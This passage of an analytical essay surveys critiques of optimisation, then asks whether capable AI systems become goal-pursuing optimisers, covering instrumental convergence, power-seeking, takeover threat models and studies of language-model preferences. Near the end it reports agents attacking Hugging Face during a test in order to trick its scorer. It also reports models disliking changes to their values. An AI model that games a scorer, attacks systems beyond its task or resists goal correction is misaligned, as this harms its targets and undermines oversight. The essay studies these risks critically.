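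Weber did not want people to stop calculating, and he doubted that a modern economy could do without money prices. But he thought formal and substantive rationality could always conflict. He also denied that precise accounting is neutral between owners and workers. A firm can calculate its costs most exactly when the owner is free to hire, dismiss and direct people at will, so the highest degree of formal rationality depends on workers having little power.

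The company could include hospital visits in its objective function, but somebody would still have to choose the value that justifies including them. Weber thought there were many such values and that nobody could choose between them by calculation.

### Horkheimer, Adorno and Heidegger

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944) that, for the Enlightenment, "whatever does not conform to the rule of computation and utility is suspect". They argued that people who had learned to control nature by calculation went on to treat each other, and themselves, the same way. They read the story of Odysseus and the Sirens as an example. To get home, Odysseus plugs his sailors' ears with wax so that they never hear the song, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear it but isn't free to act on it.

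Horkheimer argued more directly in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that if reason can only find means, nobody can call an end unreasonable. A man who efficiently starves a city is then as rational as one who efficiently feeds it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also sets no standard for ends. An economist can accept that and leave ends to ethics. Horkheimer thought reason itself had to judge ends, but he said little about how it could. Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, later objected that if all modern reasoning is a tool of control, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

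Horkheimer and Adorno were thinking of large bureaucracies that treat individuals as part of a mass. In the 1960s Horkheimer compared customers facing standard brands in a department store to factory workers. Tinline points out in The Ideas Letter that optimisation now works the other way, with companies collecting data on each customer and tailoring the service to that person. This encourages people to see corporations as responsive and democratic government as slow. Tinline also thinks that the software used for this coaxes people into behaving more like the self-interested maximisers of economic theory. This claim is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

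Martin Heidegger, whose work Dreyfus drew on, argued in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture, that modern technology is a way of seeing in which everything appears as a stock of resources available for use. A power station turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure, and even the view of the river becomes something for the tourist industry to sell. He thought people appear this way too, as when administrators talk about a clinic's supply of patients. The "workforce optimisation" models that Laufer and colleagues discuss would fit his argument, since some assume that an employer can allocate people's time freely, or that performance figures are enough to decide whom to lay off.

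Heidegger's critique of treating people as resources gives no way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. A surgeon's rota treats working hours as a resource, and surgeons may be glad of a well-planned one. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, called mechanised farming "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. An account that treats the two as essentially the same leaves out the most important differences between them.

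### Habermas on influence and agreement

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas drew a more usable distinction, between strategic and communicative action. People act strategically when they use whatever works to get others to do something, and communicatively when they give reasons, leave others free to reject them, and are prepared to change their own minds.

A council that wants a new bus lane could test twenty leaflets and send everyone the one that produces the fewest complaints. Or it could hold a meeting to explain its plan, and the residents might convince it that the lane belongs on another street. The council knows from the start what counts as success when it tests leaflets, but at the meeting it is looking for an agreement whose content nobody can specify beforehand.

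This makes agreement awkward to optimise. A council that maximised the number of residents who say yes would have a reason to trick them. It could restrict itself to honest arguments, but it would still be choosing the best honest way to get its lane. To be willing to lose the argument, the council would have to let its goal change, as Dewey thought goals do.

Habermas accepted strategic action in markets, where a customer can buy bread without agreeing with the baker about anything else. He objected to what he called colonisation, in which money and administrative power replace discussion in areas that depend on it, such as family life and education. The philosopher Nancy Fraser replied in 1985 that money, power and unpaid labour have always shaped families too, and that Habermas made the home look more innocent than it is. Her criticism affects how he divides society into spheres more than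 his distinction between strategic action and discussion aimed at agreement, which applies to conversations in any setting.

### The day-care fines

One of the best-known experiments on putting a price on an obligation took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The contract did not say what would happen if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000) counted late collections for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least 10 minutes late. They withdrew it without explanation at the start of week 17.

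The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, calculated from the figures for individual centres.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

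Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. The fine was assigned to centres at random, so the season or the kind of parents is unlikely to explain the increase, though ten centres in one part of one city is a small sample. The fine was also small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have stopped parents coming late.

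The title suggests the popular explanation, that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and now felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also develop another explanation, in which parents didn't know before the fine how a centre might respond to frequent lateness. It might have excluded their child. From the small fine, parents learned that nothing much worse would happen, and they remembered this after the fine ended. The gradual rise over the first few weeks fits this account, because parents could have been testing how the centres would react.

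The two explanations have different implications for the social critique. If the fine replaced an obligation, the result is a small example of what Habermas feared, but if it gave parents information, they may have been optimising all along. Either way, it was a mistake to expect the fine to raise the cost of lateness and change nothing else. The experiment didn't measure what parents believed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

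Later researchers described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and this effect disappeared when the fine was removed. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, found the same pattern. People may not predict their own behaviour accurately, so the surveys don't refute the original experiment, but they are a reason not to treat its result as a general law about fines.

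### Rosa on goods that control destroys

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2018) that modern societies try to make everything visible, accessible, manageable and useful, and that some goods disappear when they succeed. A friend's affection, for example, matters because it is the friend's own response. A person who could guarantee it with a pill or a tested sequence of compliments would get the smiles and invitations without being liked. Rosa doesn't think such goods must be wholly beyond our influence, since friendship also requires a friend who can be reached.

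In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster, a philosopher of rational choice, described states that are "essentially by-products", which people can't bring about by aiming at them directly. Someone who tries hard to be spontaneous will fail, and someone who keeps checking whether she has fallen asleep will stay awake.

One can still optimise the conditions. A host can invite people who are likely to get on, cook something good, and then stop managing the evening. But Rosa's argument rules out treating the good itself as an output to monitor and adjust, because a host who keeps measuring how well the dinner is going will spoil it.

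Rosa relies mostly on experiences that he expects readers to recognise. Sleep is one area with a little clinical evidence. In 2017 Kelly Glazer Baron and colleagues described three patients who had become preoccupied with improving their sleep-tracker figures, and suggested that anxiety about these figures could make insomnia worse. They described too few patients to show how common the problem is.

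### Services that adjust to behaviour

Scholars of digital media use "optimisation" more broadly than Dantzig did. Some define it as a form of governance in which an institution calculates the best way of doing something, backs the result with its authority, and uses software to bring people's behaviour into line with it as they act. They add that a calculated optimum makes everything else look like a shortfall. For example, a night's sleep can only be scored 15 points below perfect once somebody has defined a perfect night.

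In *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), Phenomenal World's interview with the computer scientist Seda Gürses and her colleague Bekah Overdorf, Gürses describes how software has changed since the 1990s. People then bought Microsoft Word in a box, and whatever they did with it stayed on their own computer. A service such as Google Docs can record every interaction, and its developers use the records to keep changing it. Gürses thinks privacy is the wrong thing to focus on because it addresses the older worry that a company would know too much about a person, whereas these services also act on groups of people and on whole places. She and her colleagues define optimisation systems as ones that "sense and manipulate the world" to extract value.

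Their main example is Waze, an app that directs drivers round traffic jams. Small towns near motorways have complained that it filled their streets with cars, and some residents falsely reported jams on their own roads to keep drivers away. These accounts are anecdotal, but the mechanism is simple. Suppose a detour through a village saves 1,000 drivers 2 minutes each and delays 300 residents by 10 minutes each. The drivers save 2,000 minutes in total and the residents lose 3,000, but an app that counts only its users' time will recommend the detour. If the residents lost only 5 minutes each, or 1,500 in total, the detour would save time overall, but they could still object that nobody had asked them. Overdorf says that such a town might once have gone to the state's highway administration, and now has to persuade a private company that its algorithm is doing harm.

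In *The end of optimization*, Karpf (2025) argues that this way of describing the big platforms is out of date. Google's search results have got worse, Facebook is full of low-quality AI-generated material, and Amazon is full of fake products, yet all three still dominate their markets and no longer seem to care. Gürses could answer that the companies are still optimising, for revenue instead of their users' experience. That may be true, but it needs evidence. If whatever a profitable company does counts as optimising something, the claim that platforms optimise is as empty as the function that gives 1 to whatever the commuter did.

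### What publishers and reviewers did

For *The Optimizers*, Berman (2022) interviewed 66 data scientists, software engineers and content creators at BuzzFeed and Upworthy, two publishers that sought much of their traffic from Facebook. He found that the publishers had changed their production routines, editorial standards, brand identity and organisational structure, as well as their headlines, to suit Facebook's algorithm.

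Interviews are a good way to learn how staff understood these changes, though they have the same limits here as in the study of law schools. The two companies are also extreme cases, since both became known for stories designed to spread online. *On optimization* (2025), a journal article drawing on 66 interviews at the same two companies over eight years, begins with the claim that "to labor in platform capitalism is to optimize". Evidence from two viral publishers is weak support for a claim about all work in platform capitalism.

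Berman also concludes that publishers are beginning to adopt the platforms' values. This would be a case of Nguyen's value capture, and it is hard to establish for the same reason. An editor who has come to believe that popular stories are the best ones may talk just like an editor who needs the traffic to pay salaries. Knowing which habits the editors kept after Facebook's algorithm stopped rewarding them would help tell the two apart.

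*No judgment* instead examined finished work, analysing 200 YouTube reviews. It found that reviewers avoided strong judgements, and linked this to the values reviewers think the platform favours. The videos alone can't reveal the motive, though. A reviewer may also be mild to keep receiving free products from manufacturers.

### Choices hidden in the formulation

The Stanford academics Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein criticise an "optimization mindset" that engineers acquire during their training. In an extract from their book *System Error* (2021), published by Time, they describe a colleague who tells students that everything in life is an optimisation problem. Their first example is Soylent, a powder that a software engineer invented because he found buying and cooking food inefficient. It supplies nutrients quickly and cheaply, but leaves out the pleasure, company and tradition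 that most people also want from a meal.

They also warn of "success disasters", in which people achieve one objective at the expense of others. Farmers have cut the time it takes to raise a chicken from 55 days to 35, for example, with bad consequences for the climate and public health.

Some of their examples prove less than they intend. They mention speed bumps near schools to show that efficiency is not always good, but a speed bump is quite an efficient way of protecting children, so the example shows only that speed is not the sole objective. A more telling example comes from a dinner in Silicon Valley about founding a small state to maximise scientific progress. One of the three asked whether the state would be a democracy, and someone answered that democracy was too slow. This treats democracy as a means to a goal the diners had already chosen, when it is also a way for people to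 decide together what their goals should be.

Laufer and colleagues look for such choices inside the mathematics. One of them is whether a value enters as a constraint or as the objective. Suppose a city can choose between four bus networks:

| Network | Yearly profit | Poorer residents who live near a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 million | 35% |
| B | £2 million | 52% |
| C | £0 | 78% |
| D | −£2 million | 95% |

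A private operator that maximises profit but must by contract serve at least half of the poorer residents will choose B. A public agency that maximises access without making a loss will choose C. Both care about access and money, and both can truthfully call their plan optimal. Laufer and colleagues note that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, so an operator will usually do little more than meet the minimum standard. They also observe that replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst plan the optimal one, so calling a plan optimal is not enough to justify it.

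### Carissimo and Korecki on open systems

Their example assumes that the city's residents stay the same whichever network it picks. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) argue that this assumption often fails in society. They write $M$ for the model that supplies the options and $f$ for the objective function, and describe three ways optimisation can go wrong.

- The model $M$ may be inaccurate. Societies are open systems, which means that things outside the model keep affecting what happens inside it. Some systems also have no shortcut, so that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. A plan that does well in ten simulated years may then fail in the eleventh.
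- Somebody has to choose the objective $f$, and using optimisation to choose it would require a further objective.
- The process of optimising may change $M$ or $f$. Carissimo and Korecki imagine trying to find the heaviest fish in an aquarium by weighing them one at a time. Some fish eat from stress and others defecate, so the weights change as the search goes on.

The third problem is the most distinctive to social life. Students study for an entrance exam once it counts, and some can afford tutors, so the exam begins to select partly for wealth. The day-care fine also changed the system it was meant to control. (Carissimo and Korecki's other example, the factory at Hawthorne where workers supposedly became more productive whenever anyone altered the lighting, is shakier. When Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original data in 2011, they found little sign of the famous pattern.)

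Optimisers can allow for some of this. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied models whose predictions affect the people they describe. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They proved that if the bank keeps retraining its model on the new data, it will settle on a stable one, provided that people's behaviour reacts weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. But a stable model is not necessarily the best one, and the proof assumes a fixed measure of error, so it doesn't cover people who come to want something different.

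A mayor who relies on experience also has an imperfect picture of the city, and her decisions change it too. The limits that Carissimo and Korecki describe therefore apply to planning in general, and they are an argument against optimisation in particular only where another method handles them better. Carissimo and Korecki suggest evolution and the economy as processes that can produce desirable results without a fixed goal, but neither is much help to a mayor who has to choose a bus network by a deadline. Karl Popper's advice in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is more practical. He recommended small reforms whose effects people can check and reverse, instead of redesigning the whole society, and a planner can use optimisation for such reforms.

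### Kidneys, explicit objectives and the question of who decides

Some of the clearest successes of optimisation, such as kidney exchange, involve people's bodies. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a match. Two such pairs can sometimes exchange donors. Suppose that pair A could exchange with B or C, and that B could also exchange with D. If a hospital arranges the first exchange it notices, between A and B, then C and D have no one to exchange with. An algorithm that searches all the combinations will match A with C and B with D, so four patients get kidneys instead of two. National programmes use similar methods on pools of hundreds of pairs, which are too large for anyone to find the best combination by hand.

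This calculation treats kidneys as a stock to allocate, as Heidegger might have said, but it is hard to see whom it wrongs. Every donor has agreed to take part and can still withdraw, and the participants all want more transplants. In Habermas's terms, they reached agreement first and then used a calculation to carry it out, whereas the village near the motorway had no such agreement with Waze.

A written objective can also be easier to challenge than an official's judgement. Laufer and colleagues cite research by Ziad Obermeyer and others on an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that correcting this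 would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They could trace the bias to its cause because they could see what the algorithm was predicting. If thousands of doctors had made the same error separately, outsiders might have detected the disparity but found no single rule to correct.

But Obermeyer's team described their access to the objective as unusual. Villagers who don't know what Waze maximises can't dispute it any more easily than an official's hunch. The argument that explicit objectives can be challenged supports optimisation only where companies and governments disclose them.

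Perhaps the problem is who sets the objective. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company board deciding what to do with its earnings. The board may put shareholders first, but it may give more to employees if it includes a union representative, and it could use the same algorithm in either case. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* makes a similar proposal for very large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, arguing that citizens have a legitimate claim to have their interests respected when platforms optimise.

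Tinline accepts much of this, despite the title of his essay, *The Cult of Optimization*. He points out that Dantzig was planning for the state, and that the method doesn't require a selfish objective. A government could set strict limits on inequality and accept the loss of efficiency. Optimisation might also be vital for reducing waste as the climate warms. But he opposes "social optimization", especially when private companies choose the goals for everyone else.

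Public control of the objective would answer Weber's worry about whose needs count, since the villagers could vote against the detour. It would do less to address the concerns of Habermas and Rosa. An elected council that tests twenty leaflets to find which one produces the fewest complaints still hasn't asked residents whether the bus lane is a good idea.

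## Whether capable AI systems must behave as optimisers

Many forecasts of AI takeover describe a system that nobody could correct because it would resist any attempt to change its goal, which it might have picked up by accident in training. These forecasts assume that a capable AI system will have goals of its own and will pursue them consistently in everything it does.

Engineers can build optimisers, such as route-finders. The dispute is over whether AI systems become optimisers as they grow more capable, even if nobody designs them to be.

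### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a highly intelligent system could have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis treats intelligence as skill in finding means, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. It concerns what is possible and doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely. Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* rejects the picture of goals behind the thesis.

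The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on is the simplest example, since a robot that is switched off can't fetch coffee. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal. If people reprogrammed a paperclip-maker to minimise paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips. Money, information and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so many agents are likely to seek them too.

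Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how these theses support forecasts of catastrophe. Slightly simplified, the argument goes like this:

1. Power, meaning the ability to influence what happens, helps with most final goals.
2. An agent that pursues its goals rationally will therefore tend to seek power unless something prevents it.
3. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and aligning an agent is difficult, so developers can't be very confident before releasing it that training has removed this tendency.
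4. A system with superhuman abilities that sought power could be catastrophic for humanity.

Tarsney defends only a version of the claim about power and isn't sure how much weight to give the argument as a whole. The argument also requires an agent whose choices all serve the same final goals. Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will choose this way.

### A money pump in three trades

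Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the train. She has a season ticket for the train and will pay £1 to swap any of the three options for one she prefers.

1. A trader offers her a bicycle for the train ticket and £1. She prefers cycling to the train, so she accepts.
2. The trader offers her a bus pass for the bicycle and £1. She prefers the bus to cycling, so she accepts.
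3. The trader offers her the original train ticket for the bus pass and £1. She prefers the train to the bus, so she accepts.

The commuter now has the ticket she started with and £3 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It doesn't work on someone who gives each way of travelling a fixed utility, because fixed utilities can't produce circular preferences. A commuter who foresaw the third offer could refuse the second, since accepting both would take her from the bicycle to the train, which she likes less. But philosophers such as Johan Gustafsson have designed more complicated pumps that also work on agents who plan ahead.

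Yudkowsky and others apply this reasoning to AI. Training rewards good results, so it should penalise systems that lose money or time in such circles. The more thoroughly training optimises a system, the closer its behaviour should come to maximising expected utility. Tarsney assumes in his own work that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of this argument for it.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

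In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. People often write as if such a theorem existed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should obey those axioms, but Thornley thinks they fail for the axiom of completeness.

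A student who doesn't rank law against music can also lose money, by exchanging a better-paid legal career for music and then music for a worse-paid legal career. Unlike the commuter's preferences, hers permit these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes a rule that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid legal career, she therefore refuses the worse-paid one. She may still return to the better-paid one, which isn't worse than music, so the rule doesn't force her to rank the two. She avoids the loss even though no utility function represents her preferences.

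Thornley's rule makes an agent's choice depend on what it gave up earlier. Arguments like Gustafsson's, and Tarsney's model, assume that a rational agent considers only what lies ahead. Ideally rational agents may ignore their past choices, but a forecast about AI needs a reason to expect real systems to do the same, and a system that records its choices could easily follow the rule.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, this doesn't imply that it will act as if it maximised expected utility. Training also can't be relied on to remove every inconsistency, because it can only penalise losses that actually occur, and a system may keep an inconsistency that nobody ever exploits.

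A weaker argument still has some force. If a company uses an AI system to buy supplies, the system will receive thousands of offers, and its developers will notice if it keeps buying back what it has just sold. They will probably train it to be consistent about money. But consistency about money doesn't require a complete ranking of every possible outcome, and consistency alone doesn't make an agent ambitious. Since any behaviour maximises something, a commuter who enjoys swapping tickets could pay £3 for three swaps and get exactly what she wants. A coherent AI system might care only about finishing the present conversation.

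### When power is worth having

Tarsney asks what an expected-utility maximiser would probably do if we knew nothing about its final goals. He models the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power at a given point in the tree when it can reach a wider range of lotteries, which assign probabilities to those outcomes.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent our ignorance of it. The method of drawing must treat all outcomes alike, give every possible pattern of utilities some chance, and make it virtually impossible for the agent to be indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares pairs of positions, using four definitions of what makes one position more powerful than another.

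| Why A is more powerful than B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside A's range, so A leaves room to improve on it in any direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| After relabelling the outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
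| After relabelling the outcomes, every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside A's range | Is more likely to choose A than B |

Relabelling allows comparisons between different kinds of power. For example, having a choice between tea and coffee can count as equal to having a choice between cake and biscuits.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had warned that one can define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivial. Tarsney grants that the first two results are elementary but thinks they still have consequences. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will risk a bad outcome to reach it, if the risk is small enough. The results also apply to survival, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

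Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so in many cases neither position is more powerful by any of these definitions. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

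| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position an unknown agent will probably choose without knowing which kind is more common.

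Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty because no expected-utility maximiser can do better than to have it, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI system with a good chance of taking control of the world than of one surrounded by strong competitors, where seeking power is risky. One agent's power need not come at the expense of others. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

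Treating an AI system's goals as random assumes complete ignorance about them, but developers know something about the systems they train. Tarsney accepts that real AI systems might predictably have goals that give them little reason to seek power. The most direct way to find out whether they do is to study the preferences of existing systems.

### Language models' answers and their utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer,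 each event's utility could vary at random around an average:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big), \qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is an event's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that utility, and $\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If $x$'s average utility is 1 higher than $y$'s, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

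A utility function fitted the larger models better, and they resembled expected-utility maximisers in other ways too:

- The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three events that the researchers sampled. Answering at random would give about 25 per cent.
- Larger models' utilities for gambles came closer to the average of the utilities of the possible prizes, weighted by probability.
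- When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.
- Larger models disliked futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues don't take this to mean that present models actively resist changes to their values.

Most larger models were strongly averse to AI gaining power by coercion. Regardless of their size, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. An agent with random goals would not be averse to coercion, so the models seem to have learned this aversion.

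Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the language models they tested have value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing could consistently report which events people generally consider better without being disposed to bring any of them about. That ranking would also show up in its internal activity. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which fits this explanation, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that the models become alike because they are trained on overlapping data.

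### How much depends on the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models keep the same preferences when a question's format changes but its wording doesn't. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They sometimes reversed the order of the possible answers and sometimes asked for a number instead of the words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries.

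The models also compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for instance by stressing individual or group achievement. Asking a model to give its reasons first significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing its assigned role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed its ratings on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three.

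In their sharpest test, Khan and colleagues revisited one of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results, that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country in each pair, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair.

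The neutral answers may conceal a real bias, since GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues point out that it may deny such preferences if asked outright. But forcing a choice can also create a preference, as it would for the student who ranks neither law nor music above the other. The two experiments show that GPT-4o's answers follow a pattern when it has to choose, but not whether it would ever act on that pattern. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances, and they don't conclude that such surveys are worthless.

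Newer studies have found the same mixture. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices about religion, animals, countries and policy made by seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, so the models' stated preferences are quite orderly, at least when the format doesn't change.

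These preferences are harder to find in what models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to make models work harder by using outcomes the models had said they preferred, with no reliable effect. Another 2026 study it mentions compared models' statements with their choices and found only moderate coherence. When the paper's own experiments let models act freely, the models behaved differently from one another, although Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' stated preferences were becoming more alike.

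A good fit can also come partly from the method. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single word or symbol, it turns its internal scores for each answer into probabilities using the same formula that economists use to describe choice. The scores for any one menu of options will therefore look like utilities, whatever produced them. To test whether they really are utilities, researchers must check that an option keeps its utility when the menu changes. The models passed part of this test. They were consistent about economic matters such as risk, but irrelevant features of the menu also affected their choices. A company that lets such a model spend its money might get different decisions from two equivalent lists of options.

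### The Hot Mess study

If a model doesn't pursue one goal consistently, it may fail in a less purposeful way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of AI systems look like the systematic pursuit of a wrong goal or like a mess. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into bias and variance, with variance measured from one attempt to the next. Their measure is

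$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. It does not measure how much error a model makes. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.03. Total error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but error-incoherence rises from 0.10 to 0.75.

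Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would want to survive. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

In every task, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but similar accuracy.

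The effect of model size varied with the difficulty of the questions. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as expected from statistical theory, but an agent can't do this after an irreversible action such as deleting a file.

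The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser. Picture a ball rolling towards the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, written mathematically as

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

The lowest point is $b$, and $A$ determines the shape of the valley, which was 50 times more steeply curved in one direction than in another. The experiment had four steps:

1. An ordinary optimising program produced many paths down the valley from random starting points.
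2. Each model learned to predict the program's next step from its present position.
3. The model started from new points and followed its own predictions.
4. The researchers compared where it ended up, over many attempts, with the lowest point.

Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. In a summary of the study, they conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine, for example, an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

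### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Critics objected that inconsistent errors are not the same as inconsistent goals. A model that is nearly always right can count as highly incoherent, and one that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as perfectly coherent. An agent can also vary its actions in pursuit of a single goal, as a poker player does by bluffing at random.

The measure has some relevance, because a system that reliably pursued a wrong goal would tend to err in the same direction each time. But an exam question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, and a system that hid its goal during tests would not reveal it by making mistakes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, which limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

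The synthetic experiment has a similar weakness. A small model that stops short of the lowest point has a large bias only because it can't follow the path, not because it is aiming for a different point. A fall in this kind of bias shows that the model's ability is improving, but we can't use it to determine when a capable system acquires the right goal.

Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't fully control for difficulty either. For some questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long argument could support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the question, and a careful person might show the same pattern. The correlation between long reasoning and inconsistent errors is still useful to anyone who relies on these systems, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause.

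Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems are optimisers, so nobody should expect AI systems to become optimisers without a lot of effort. Systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small share, yet training produces them. AI companies put a lot of effort into making their systems complete long tasks. The researchers can reply that this effort reduces the total number of errors but not necessarily the share that are inconsistent. This reply defends their measurement, but a system that rarely fails at long tasks is also better at carrying out a harmful plan.

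### A goal for the length of one task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, an incident that doesn't fit either picture neatly. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

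The agents worked together on the same problem for days, which counts against expecting capable systems to fail mainly through aimless mistakes. They also sought information as a means to something else, which fits the idea of instrumental convergence. But the goal they sought it for came from the test, which makes this a kind of reward hacking, and nothing in their stated reason suggests a goal they would have carried into their next job. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

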